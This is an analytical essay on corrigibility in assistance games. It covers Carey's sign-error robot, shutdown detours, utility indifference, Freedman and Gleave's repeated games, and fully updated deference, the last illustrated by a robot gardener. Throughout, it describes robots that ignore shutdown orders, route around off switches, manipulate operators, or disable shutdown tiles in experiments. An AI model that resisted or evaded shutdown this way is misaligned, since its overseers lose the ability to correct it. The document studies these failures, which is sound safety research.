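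In the main study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, once with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert, and once with an actual expert, in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The comparisons with building alone and with the expert are more informative than the one with the imitating assistant, which built only about 3% of a house in simulation.

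Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. This went beyond obedience, because the person had corrected only one block. The theory of assistance games predicts this behavior for a robot that treats a correction as evidence about the goal.

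The evidence for this consists of examples and participants' comments. The study didn't measure how often the assistant followed a correction, how many corrections it needed, or what it did when a correction conflicted with something it was confident about. The literal robot in the block game fails in that last case.

The Minecraft study also doesn't test shutdown. The person can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, and none of these switches the assistant off. Unlike in the block game, some goals make it best for the assistant to stop. If the blueprint matches what is already standing, every further change loses a point. The person might convey such a goal by stopping work. But the assistant trained on complete houses, so it would probably respond to a half-finished wall and an idle person by continuing to build.

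## A robot with a mistake in its reward function

The robot in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* may have the wrong idea of what a person might want, because its programmers may have made a mistake in the reward function itself. This differs from misreading her actions, which a robot can do even when it has the right idea of what she might want. Carey wrote the paper in response to *The Off-Switch Game* while he was an assistant research fellow at MIRI. As in the work of Milli and colleagues, the robot receives orders and decides whether to follow them. Carey adds an order to shut down, which the person can give only in certain states of the game.

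### A sign error

The robot can take a safe action, which is worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action either earns her 2 or loses her 50. The robot has this formula with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a sign error gives it 2 + 52θ instead, and it believes that the risky action earns her either 2 or 54. The robot does not know that such a mistake is possible.

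A correct robot treats her order as evidence about θ and follows it. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. She can never earn more than 2 in the other cases, so the total is negative whatever her strategy. The best she can do is to order the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1:

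0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. The risky action now takes two steps, and after the first step the human can order the robot to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot ignores the order, and the human still loses 50.

This robot is uncertain about the reward, as an assistance game requires, but only about whether carrying on is good or very good. In the off-switch game, the value of waiting for a faultless human was the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss. Here the robot expects a gain of 28 and no loss, so waiting has no value, or negative value if she might press the switch by accident. The robot also learns nothing from her order. By its formula, carrying on is best for both values of θ, so it treats an order to stop as a slip, and Carey's robot considers slips equally likely in both cases. If it did learn that θ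 was 1, it would expect a gain of 54 and have even more reason to continue.

The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are examples. With the same payoffs, the person would break even if about 6% of robots were faulty. But a faulty robot ignores the button no matter how rare such robots are.

### Taking the decision away from the robot

Designers could hard-code the robot to shut down whenever the person orders it to, and let it decide everything else by its reward function. Suppose she always orders the safe action first and shutdown second. A correct robot takes the safe action, and she gets a reward of 1. A faulty robot begins the risky action, so she shuts it down and gets 0. Her average reward is 0.9, but she could get 1.45 by letting the robot go ahead when θ is 0.

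The faulty robot knows that it is hard-coded to obey, but it still enters the state where the human can stop it, because it expects her to agree with its plan. It thinks she would press the button only by mistake. The repair fails in Carey's next game, which adds a detour that leads to the same risky payoff and avoids the state with the button. Carey explains in the published version that the robot takes the detour because a person who makes mistakes might press the button.

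The robot gains very little from the detour. The human can give four possible orders in the button state, and the robot assumes that she picks at random less than 1% of the time, so it puts the chance of an accidental shutdown below 0.25%. It expects the detour to save it less than 0.07, on an action that it values at 28. But the detour carries no penalty, so the robot takes it, and she loses 50 as before.

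A correct robot prefers the route past the button, where the human can still stop it, to the detour. If she orders the risky action, the robot still allows for a chance of about 0.3% that the order was a mistake and θ is 1. If her error rate is 1%, it expects about 1.99 from the route past the button and 1.83 from the detour. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The off-switch theorem's incentive is therefore present only in the robots that seldom need stopping.

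Agents with no mistake in their reward can also learn to evade a shutdown order that they cannot refuse. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained small neural networks to cross a grid to a goal. Their route passed over a tile that triggered a shutdown order nine times out of ten, unless they had first pressed a button to disable it. Agents that could refuse the order usually did. Of the agents that could not refuse, 62% disabled the tile first in one version of the grid and 80% in another, and at most 2% shut down on order. Because these agents were maximising a fixed reward, the experiment tests hard-coded shutdown, not assistance games.

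### Paying the robot to shut down

If the robot avoids the button because it would lose reward by shutting down, designers could reward it for shutting down. Carey tries a reward of 100, which appears only in the robot's reward function because the person gains nothing from a shutdown. The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the correct one, and the game's value is 0.

The reward must be at least 28 to make the faulty robot stop, because the robot expects 28 from carrying on. A correct robot can never earn more than 2 by working.

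*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a design in which the robot wants to be shut down. It accepts that such an agent will press its own off button if it can reach it, and treats this as a tripwire, because an AI that works out how to escape human control will switch itself off instead of doing harm. It also argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button, which Soares and colleagues had pointed out, is not so serious. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. That would justify the shutdowns in 5% of Carey's cases. In the other 95%, the robot shuts down even though it could have earned the person 1 or 2.

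If the robot can't shut itself down, a large reward for obeying a shutdown order gives it a reason to provoke one. In a second experiment by Hudson, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to their goal. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates often ignored ripe fruit beside them and sought supervised unripe fruit to get updated.

### Paying it exactly the right amount

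The last repair is the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues examined, usually called utility indifference, which gives a robot that is shut down the same reward it would have expected from continuing. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that prefers not to be destroyed has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and indifference is meant to remove that reason.

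With this compensation, the faulty robot in Carey's game gets the same payoff whether or not the person stops it at the button, so its choice depends only on how the detour itself changes its payoff. If the detour lowers its payoff by 0.01, the robot goes past the button, she stops it, and her strategy of ordering the safe action and then shutdown is worth 0.9 again. If the detour raises its payoff by 0.01, the robot takes the detour and she may lose 50. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, because the robot might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources.

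The compensation also affects the correct robot. Without it, that robot had a reason to pass the button, worth about 0.16, because she might save it from a loss of 50. With full compensation, the correct robot loses the same 50 if it shuts down when θ is 1, so it calculates that she can't save it from the loss, and it too will take the detour for 0.01.

The table compares the games that include a button. The person always orders the safe action first and then shutdown. The last column gives the 2015 requirement that Carey considers violated.

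| Game | What the faulty robot does | Her expected reward | Broken requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to shut down | Ignores the order | −1.5 | Shut down when told to |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down when ordered | 0.9 | – |
| Hard-coded, free detour | Takes the detour | −1.5 | Don't prevent the press |
| Hard-coded, reward of 100 for shutdown | Shuts itself down, as does the correct robot | 0 | Don't press your own button |
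| Hard-coded, compensation, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down when ordered | 0.9 | – |
| Hard-coded, compensation, detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | −1.5 | Don't prevent the press |

Carey also counts the detours as failures of the fourth requirement, which concerns sub-agents, because a robot that would go around its button would also turn itself into a robot without one. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, one aim of the scheme is to prevent this by making the AI want to keep the switch even if it can modify itself.

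The designers could instead set the compensation to the reward the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown, including by the detour. But then the robot is indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, and nothing determines which it chooses. If the designers break the tie by having it defer to the person, it will defer whenever it has the option of shutting down, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unresolved.

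Carey and Everitt attribute the difficulty to how an agent with this compensation plans: it assumes no shutdown order could come, so it doesn't prepare for one. They analyse a variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Under this variant, the agent plans both for receiving the order and for not receiving it, but ignores its own influence over which happens. It therefore has a reason to stay able to shut down, and a large enough penalty for failing to do so would outweigh a gain of 0.01 from the detour. But it has no reason to keep its operator well informed. In one of their examples, an agent that gains slightly by manipulating its operator does so under both the compensation and causal indifference, and she sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she needs.

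Hudson's own method lets an agent refuse updates without penalty and then rewards it as if it had refused. This method also depends on the sign of a small number, the reward the agent loses by disrupting the update channel. It removes the incentive to block an update through actions that themselves reduce reward, but not through actions that don't, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel always reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

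### One small module

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little of the system as possible. People use a shutdown button when other assurances have failed, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being correct. The test that Milli and colleagues proposed for missing features does not meet this standard, because a robot that confuses shutting down with another action can pass the test and still never shut down.

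Carey proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it, even if the reward function, the prior or the set of actions is wrong.

In these games, a working override seems easier to build than a robot that lets the human use it. In the game with the free detour, the hard-coded shutdown works, but the robot never enters a state where the human can use it. Verifying the module's code would prove that the robot stops when the order arrives, but not that it lets the order arrive. That depends on the robot's incentives, which come from the unverified part of the system. Carey thinks that a system with all of these properties is quite feasible within the assistance-game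 framework, but doesn't describe one. Later designs, including the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), give the robot separate goals for safety.

A module like this has one advantage over an incentive to defer. Carey and Everitt note that obedience to a shutdown order can be defined without reference to what people value, so a mistake about values needn't affect it. But the module still needs a correct definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network, and it would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to other agents.

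### Does every method fail this way?

Adam Gleave defends assistance games in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that misspecification is a real problem and that some methods are more fragile than others, but says that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers who proposed the framework never believed that it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

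Carey grants that some part of the system has to work. The games also partly support Gleave, because the detour defeats hard-coded shutdown too. A robot that maximised a fixed reward with the same sign error would do just as much harm, so the assistance game doesn't create this danger.

But the reply doesn't account for which robots fail. Suppose that a hard-coded switch has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of whether the reward function is wrong, and there is no detour. The person then loses 50 in 0.5% of cases, and her best strategy is worth 1.20. The robot's own incentive to stop is also missing in 10% of robots, but these are exactly the robots with the wrong reward function, so her best strategy is worth −1.05. A backup is useful if it tends to work when the main system fails. An incentive that the robot calculates from its reward function fails when the reward function is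 wrong, so it is a poor backup even if it fails no more often than other methods. Carey and Everitt say explicitly that a corrigible system was supposed to help its operators despite errors, including errors in its utility function.

Supporters of assistance games could respond by giving the robot some doubt about its reward function, and very little would be enough here. If the faulty robot gave the correct formula a probability of 0.4%, and assumed that the person picks at random 1% of the time, a shutdown order would convince it to stop, and it would prefer the button to the free detour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes Carey's result as showing that a robot may still be incorrigible if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified.

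This works for a sign error because somebody has thought of sign errors. For general protection, Carey argues, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which can also contain mistakes. Another commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* recommends including many different models, using models that don't fix the possibilities in advance, or changing the updating rule so that it copes better with wrong models. Each of these would make the robot correctable after a wider range of mistakes, but a shutdown button is also supposed to guard against mistakes in the code that implements them.

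## A robot that acts many times and must pay to ask

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot makes a single decision, that the person answers without mistakes, and that asking her carries no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave drop the three assumptions one at a time and look for a fix each time. They argue from small examples and prove no general theorems. One example is enough to show that a guarantee doesn't extend to a new game, but not how often or how badly it fails.

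The robot has two actions, a and b, and plays for a fixed number of rounds. In each round it can take one of these actions, propose one, do nothing, or shut down. Doing nothing and shutting down are both worth 0, but only shutting down ends the game. If the robot proposes an action, the person either approves it or tells the robot to shut down. The robot then decides what to do, and it can disobey an order to shut down.

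### Ninety-nine more rounds

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, a is worth −1 and b is worth +1. The robot knows neither value, and gives b a 10% chance of being worth +1 and a 90% chance of being worth −1. It proposes a in the first round, and the person tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, the robot would have no reason to refuse. But with 99 rounds left, it can do nothing for the rest of this round, propose b in the next, and keep taking b if the person approves. This is worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average, and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot stays on.

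The robot has ignored an explicit order to shut down, which Freedman and Gleave count as incorrigible. But it hasn't done what she objected to, and she ends up with 99 instead of nothing. She had only two possible replies, so she could reject action a only by telling the robot to shut down.

A robot that obeyed every such order would serve her worse. She would do better to approve a, lose 1, and hope the robot proposed b next, which would leave her with 98. (This calculation is not in the post.) With so few replies, strict obedience gives her a reason to answer dishonestly. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person has no reason to deceive a robot that maximises her payoff if her choices contain no random error, but they leave repeated games to future work.

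### A third reply

Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting her say "wait", which rejects the proposal without telling the robot to shut down. If a is bad and b is good, a person who makes no mistakes now says "wait", and she orders a shutdown only if neither action is worth taking. The order is therefore evidence about b as well as a, so the robot gains nothing by staying on.

The repair makes the robot indifferent between shutting down and staying on, because a robot that stays on and does nothing for 99 rounds also gets 0. Whether it shuts down therefore depends on how its designers break the tie. The post mentions indifference only for a robot that is certain both actions are worth exactly 0, but it follows from the rules of the game whenever neither action is worth taking.

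Any chance of human error can turn this tie into a reason to stay on. Suppose the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that the human confuses "wait" with "shut down" 1% of the time. After a shutdown order, the robot still thinks there is a 1% chance that b is good. With 99 rounds left and free questions, staying on to ask about b is worth nearly 1, even if her later answers are also wrong 1% of the time. With one round left, it would be worth nothing, because a single approval would only raise that chance back to 50%. In a longer game, less doubt about the order is enough to make the robot ignore it.

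The "wait" reply does remove an ambiguity. When a person has only two replies, a robot that ignores "shut down" may have understood that she meant "not that". An observer can therefore learn little from its disobedience about what it would do if she really wanted it off.

In their work on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues separate the two meanings further. The person's message contains her preferences between actions and, separately, whether she wants the robot to shut down. The robot can block a shutdown or cause one, but they require that blocking always be an inferior choice when she has ordered a shutdown and that causing one always be inferior when she hasn't.

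A robot may also accept one kind of control but not another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies robots whose objective is to preserve people's power. In one simulated example, the robot can enable a pause button and a destroy button, and for some parameter values it enables only the pause button. People in the example can undo a pause but not destruction. The example isn't an assistance game, but it suggests that a robot's obeying an order to wait is poor evidence that it would obey an order to switch off.

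### Approving a whole plan

A robot that acts over many rounds can propose a plan for all of them, including what it will do after each possible answer from the person. For example, it might ask for feedback in rounds 1 and 3, shut down if told to, and otherwise continue until round 4. Freedman and Gleave use such plans to turn the repeated game into a one-round game, in which the person approves or rejects an entire plan. The off-switch theorem then applies again, but only if the person can judge the plan without mistakes.

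They claim that this is much harder than judging a single action. That is plausible, since a plan that responds to a yes or a no in each of ten rounds can unfold in 1,024 ways, but they offer no data on how quickly people's judgement gets worse. If it does get worse, the robot has more reason to overrule her, because it defers only while her error rate is below the threshold set by its own confidence.

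Suppose the human misjudges each step 2% of the time, and one misjudged step makes her answer about the whole plan wrong. If a good plan is worth +10 and a bad one −8, a robot that is 60% sure a plan is good defers to her on plans of up to 21 steps. At 80% it defers on plans of up to nine steps, at 95% on plans of up to two, and at 99% it doesn't defer even on a one-step plan.

Freedman and Gleave suggest, as an ad hoc workaround, that the human approve only plans in which the robot asks before every action. She can check this by inspection, and then has to judge only one simple action at a time. If she never misjudges a simple action, the theorem applies at each step.

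Small steps help less if she still makes some mistakes. In the illustration above, splitting a ten-step plan into single steps cuts her error rate from 18% to 2%. But if the plan is good only when every step is good, a robot that is 80% sure of the whole plan must be about 98% sure of each step on average. With the same ratio of gains to losses, the error rate it tolerates falls from 17% to 1.8%, so it still prefers to bypass her. Small steps restore deference if a long plan is harder to judge than its parts taken together. This is likely if she has to keep track of many branches, but nobody has measured it for these plans.

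A commenter on the post doubts that people can safely judge small actions. A person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they would do, while a more competent robot might. One author shares the concern and adds that choosing the scale of an action is an unsolved problem. Making paperclips, running a paperclip factory and bending a piece of wire can each count as one action.

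### What an answer is worth

Asking about every step also takes up the person's time and attention. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless.

How much an answer is worth to the robot depends on its beliefs. If it thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −8 otherwise, a faultless answer from the person is worth 0.4, as in the one-round game, so the robot acts without asking if asking costs more than that. If she errs 2% of the time, her answer is worth only 0.2. But if the bad outcome is −100, a faultless answer is worth 5. When questions are costly, the robot skips the least important ones first, as long as its beliefs about what could go wrong are realistic.

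If the robot will take the same action in each of 100 rounds, one answer at the start covers all of them and is worth 40, so the robot would ask even if the question cost almost that much. If it will take 100 different actions, it needs 100 answers, each worth 0.4. If each question costs 0.5, the robot asks none, and it expects about five of its actions to harm her. On average she is still slightly better off than if it had asked every time.

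Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that is already certain of the person's utility function. They prove that such a robot is indifferent about deferring to a faultless person if asking carries no penalty, but never defers to her if asking carries any penalty. They conclude that someone who values the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot.

Freedman and Gleave describe such a robot as disabling its off switch, because their game, like the original, treats every failure to defer as the same move. They point out that a robot can act without asking and still shut down when told to. This distinction is important, but their game doesn't represent it. The person gets a turn only after the robot proposes something, so she can't interrupt a robot that acts without asking. Their statement that the robot would still obey an explicit order is therefore an assumption, and it is hard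 to reconcile with the 100-round example, in which a robot with the same objective refuses such an order.

### Do the failures stay mild?

Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully". Their disobedient robots typically pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that prompted the shutdown order. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and ask whether researchers could define a "sufficiently corrigible" robot and bound the chance that it does something catastrophic.

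The robot in the 100-round game behaves this way, but a robot acts without pausing if the penalty for asking outweighs the benefit. A robot that doubts the person's judgement can even do what she rejected. Suppose it is 95% sure that an action is good, the action is worth +10 if good and −8 if bad, and the robot knows that she errs 10% of the time. After she rejects the action, the robot still puts the chance that it is good at 68% and expects to gain 4.2 from it, so in a one-round game it goes ahead.

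If the robot can ask again, the outcome is better. A second rejection lowers the probability to 19%, and the robot drops the idea. The robot would accept a penalty of up to about 1.6 to get this second answer. So this failure is mild if there is time for another question, the penalty for asking is small, and her mistakes are independent. If she misunderstood the proposal the first time, she may well misunderstand it again, and a robot that knows this has little reason to ask twice.

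The commenter who worried about small actions also doubts that assistance games are nearly corrigible. These games let people correct the robot's beliefs about its objective, but the commenter wants a robot that people can correct at every level. A co-author of the post replied that it claims only that some of the failures are mild, and that robots in these games "possibly" behave this way. The claim that the failures are mild is therefore a conjecture based on a few examples.

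Neth argues that a robot that defers in almost all cases could still be unsafe, because a single failure could be irreversible and misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be extremely rare. The risk grows over repeated rounds. A robot with a one in 1,000 chance of an irreversible failure in each round has a 63% chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 rounds.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) gives one way to make degrees of corrigibility precise. It describes the off-switch game with two probabilities, that the person prefers the action and that she acts rationally, and maps the regions in which the robot is corrigible. The further a robot is inside such a region, the more its confidence or her reliability can change while it still defers. This measures how easily the robot stops deferring, but Freedman and Gleave's question about catastrophe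 also depends on what it does afterwards.

### Would anyone want a strictly corrigible assistant?

In his comment on the post, Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. He would prefer an assistant that asked for approval only when it was genuinely uncertain to one that asked before every minor action. He sees assistance games and corrigibility as two extremes, the first aimed at maximising reward and the second at never doing the wrong thing, even when the robot's model is mistaken. He thinks a practical system needs some of both, but that there is no good theory of how to combine them.

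His example is a good argument against constant questions, but corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015 doesn't require them. A robot that cleans the house all day without asking anything, and stops as soon as it is told to, accepts correction in the ordinary sense. It looks incorrigible only by the measure used in the off-switch game. The case against strict corrigibility is stronger when the order itself is a mistake, as when a toddler presses the switch in a moving car.

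Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. For example, an action might be worth +10 to the person if it is right and −8 if it is wrong. A robot that is 95% sure the action is right, when the evidence supports only 60%, values a faultless answer at 0.4 (5% of 8) instead of 3.2 (40% of 8). If asking subtracts 1 from the payoff, the robot acts without asking, and the person is worse off by 2.2 on average than if it had asked.

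## A robot that expects to learn what people want

An assistant that asks only when it is uncertain asks less as it learns. It stops asking once it is fully updated, meaning that it has learned all it can about the person's reward from the available evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Rohin Shah explains in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* that such a robot maximises the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. This is equivalent to maximising a known objective, and gives the robot the same reason to disable a shutdown button.

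The robots that Milli and colleagues simulated also became less obedient as they learned. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a robot that expects to learn what people want has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

### Guessing, handing over and watching

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the argument using an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. A robot gardener provides a numerical example. Its owner has an empty plot and wants vegetables, a lawn or a pond, and the robot considers these equally likely. She gets 1 if the robot builds what she wants and 0.1 if it builds something else. She could also do the work herself, which would give her 0.6 because she knows what she wants but is less skilled than the robot.

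If the robot builds its best guess, she gets (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4 on average. Switching off and leaving the work to her is better. Suppose the robot starts on a pond anyway and she reaches for the off switch. The robot concludes that she doesn't want a pond, which leaves two possibilities, so a new guess would give her 0.55 on average. Leaving the work to her is still better, so the robot lets her press the switch.

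This holds only if there is no good compromise. If half a lawn and a few vegetables were worth 0.7 to her whatever she wanted, the robot would build that instead of handing over.

The robot can also refuse to be switched off, find out what she wants by watching what she buys at the garden centre or asking her, and then build the right thing. If the delay lowers the payoff by 0.05, this option yields 0.95.

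| What the robot does | Expected value at the start | Expected value after ruling out the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Builds its best guess | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Hands over to the owner | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stays on, learns, then builds | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The robot therefore defers only while it has no other way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the off-switch paper.

The robot may refuse to be switched off even if it isn't certain to learn her goal. If it expects to identify her goal with probability q, staying on is worth 0.1 + 0.9q − 0.05, which is more than 0.6 when q is above about 0.61. Suppose she picks one of three tools, the right one is worth 1 to her and the others 0, and her β is 2. That single choice reveals her goal 79% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the robot would refuse to be switched off in order to see which tool she picks.

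Making the robot more uncertain doesn't help either. With 100 possible gardens, a guess is worth only 0.109, but staying on is still worth about 0.95 if the robot can find out which one she wants. Alexander describes the argument that, with a million things people could want, a robot's own guess is so poor that it would defer to almost anyone. This is correct when the robot's alternative to deferring is to guess.

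Neth doubts that robots will always value learning or trust their own updating, and here those doubts count in favour of deference. But they would have to be large to make the gardener defer, since it stays on even if it expects to get her goal wrong more than a third of the time.

### Why it resists before it has learned anything

On the first day, the robot has no idea which of the three gardens she wants. It can't predict which one it will later believe she wants, because if it could, it would believe that already. But it expects to learn more, and this makes staying on worth 0.95 today.

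The formula from the off-switch game gives the same result. Staying on to learn and then build is worth 0.35 more to her than handing over, whether she wants vegetables, a lawn or a pond. The expected loss L from this plan is zero, so the value of letting her decide, min{G, L}, is also zero. If she presses the switch by mistake with probability e, the value is −0.35e. Although the robot is very uncertain about her goal, it is certain that it should stay on, and only uncertainty about staying on would make it defer. If she presses the switch, the robot treats this as a mistake, as Carey's faulty robot did.

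Stuart Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley developed assistance games, objects to the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell says the robot starts from a weak prior, converges gradually, and in the meantime acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. He says the robot in Yudkowsky's scenario proposes to do nothing and keep observing. He sees no problem with this if it is guaranteed to be harmless, and says the off-switch theorem applies again if it isn't.

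Russell is right about the theorem. Suppose the gardener thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot is blocking something important, which would be a loss of 2 for her. Staying on then has an expected loss of about 0.08 and an expected gain of 0.33, so the robot lets her switch it off as long as she errs less than about 20% of the time. But the robot could also move somewhere harmless and watch from there, and then it would have no reason to defer.

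Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its uncertainty, which can happen well before it is certain. The robot can foresee this point and will defend itself now to reach it. In the garden example, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.009. If another day of watching reduces value by 0.01, the robot stops watching once it expects a day to add less than about 1.1 points.

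Shutdown is more attractive to the robot if people can repair it and turn it back on. Suppose that after a shutdown there is a 90% chance that the owner restarts it and gets 0.95, and a 10% chance that she does the work herself. Accepting shutdown is then worth 0.915, and the robot would stop resisting if disabling the switch reduced its expected value by more than 0.035. This works for routine maintenance, but less well if she wants to change what the robot thinks people might want, because the robot would expect the changed version to work toward the wrong garden.

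### When the robot cannot learn

If the robot resists correction because it expects to learn, its designers might try to make the reward unlearnable. Yudkowsky, in *Moral uncertainty*, describes an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history. If it considered both equally likely and no evidence could ever settle the question, it would behave exactly like an agent that valued cake at 9.

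The gardener would behave in the same way if it believed that nothing its owner did was evidence about her goal, because it would then have no reason to hand over to her. It expected 0.6 from her work because she knew what she wanted. If her actions were unrelated to her goal, she would aim at the right garden only a third of the time. Assuming she achieves 60% of what the gardener would with any garden, handing over is worth 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 from guessing.

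A robot therefore defers only if it believes that people's actions reflect their goals, but with that belief it can also learn the goals by watching people. Designers could let the robot observe only whether people use the off switch, as in the off-switch game, but a robot that never saw people's other actions would make a poor assistant.

The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* suggests that people who hope uncertainty will make AI cautious are really thinking of expected information gain, or how much the robot expects its beliefs to change. The post measures this as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the robot's present beliefs to its future ones. A robot that considers three goals equally likely can expect to gain at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however long it watches, and once it has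 gained them it has no reason left to be cautious.

Expected information gain explains caution better than it explains deference. The gardener has a lot to learn on its first day, so it rightly avoids digging up the plot, but for the same reason it won't let anyone switch it off.

### Does the refusal do any harm?

So far the robot's refusal has harmed nobody. If the owner wants vegetables, a lawn or a pond, she gets 0.95 from a robot that resists shutdown and 0.6 from one that complies. Rohin Shah defends assistance games on these grounds. He argues that if the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound, by the time it has nothing more to learn it will know that people don't like being killed and do like being happy, so maximising the average reward should go well. He considers it hardly catastrophic if a robot disables its switch, then does nothing but observe until it understands why someone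 wanted to turn it off. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls a robot that prevents shutdown but has a sound distribution over rewards "aligned but not corrigible".

Even when the prior is sound, Good's theorem might not apply. Neth notes that the theorem assumes learning changes only the agent's beliefs, whereas a robot's proposals might change what a person wants. A robot gardener that finds ponds easiest could talk its owner into wanting one. Neth adds that the problem would remain even if the robot allowed itself to be switched off.

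But the robot may refuse correction if her goal is missing from its list. Suppose she wants to keep an old oak on the plot, and the robot's reward functions give trees no value. It watches her, concludes that she probably wants the pond garden out of the three, and refuses to be switched off.

| What the owner wants | What the robot expects from refusing | What she gets if it refuses | What she gets if it hands over |
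|---|---|---|---|
| The pond it has in mind | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| A slightly different pond, so that its design is 1% less good | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| A wildflower meadow | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| A meadow around the oak, which the pond would destroy | 0.95 | −5 | 0.6 |

The robot makes the same calculation in every row, so it resists as firmly when it is about to destroy the oak as when it is about to build the right pond. Its resistance is therefore no evidence about whether it is right. Carey's sign error had the same effect.

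The robot's designers may know that they could have left something out. Suppose there is a 6% chance that she has an oak like this one, and otherwise she wants one of the three gardens. A robot that always refuses shutdown gives her 0.94 × 0.95 − 0.06 × 5 = 0.59 on average, about the same as having no robot. If the robot stops on command, and she gives the command only when the oak is in danger, she gets 0.93. The working switch raises her average by 0.34, but the robot ignores this gain because it assigns zero probability to her having such an oak.

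The harm in this example comes from the prior, since a robot with a fixed goal of building ponds would also destroy the oak. But uncertainty about the reward didn't make this robot correctable, though supporters of assistance games had hoped it would.

### The dispute over the prior

Alexander thinks Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. He doesn't take a side, because both have much more expertise than he does. In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Russell says an AI could become certain of a very bad reward function only if somebody gave it a prior that ruled out everything else. In the paperclip example, the AI would have to start out certain that people want the universe covered in office supplies, and unsure only about which kind and what colour.

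Russell's book *Human Compatible*, as Rohin Shah summarises it, says that the robot should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more whenever those explain people's behaviour badly. If it kept adding them, it would approach something like the universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may require too much computation.

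A robot can learn from a person's actions that she wants something it first thought very unlikely. Suppose the robot gardener starts with a probability of one in 1,000 that the owner cares about the oak, and each time she waters it or walks round it, that action is ten times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After three such actions, the robot considers it about as likely as not that she cares, and after five it is 99% sure. If it had started with a probability of zero, none of her actions would have raised it.

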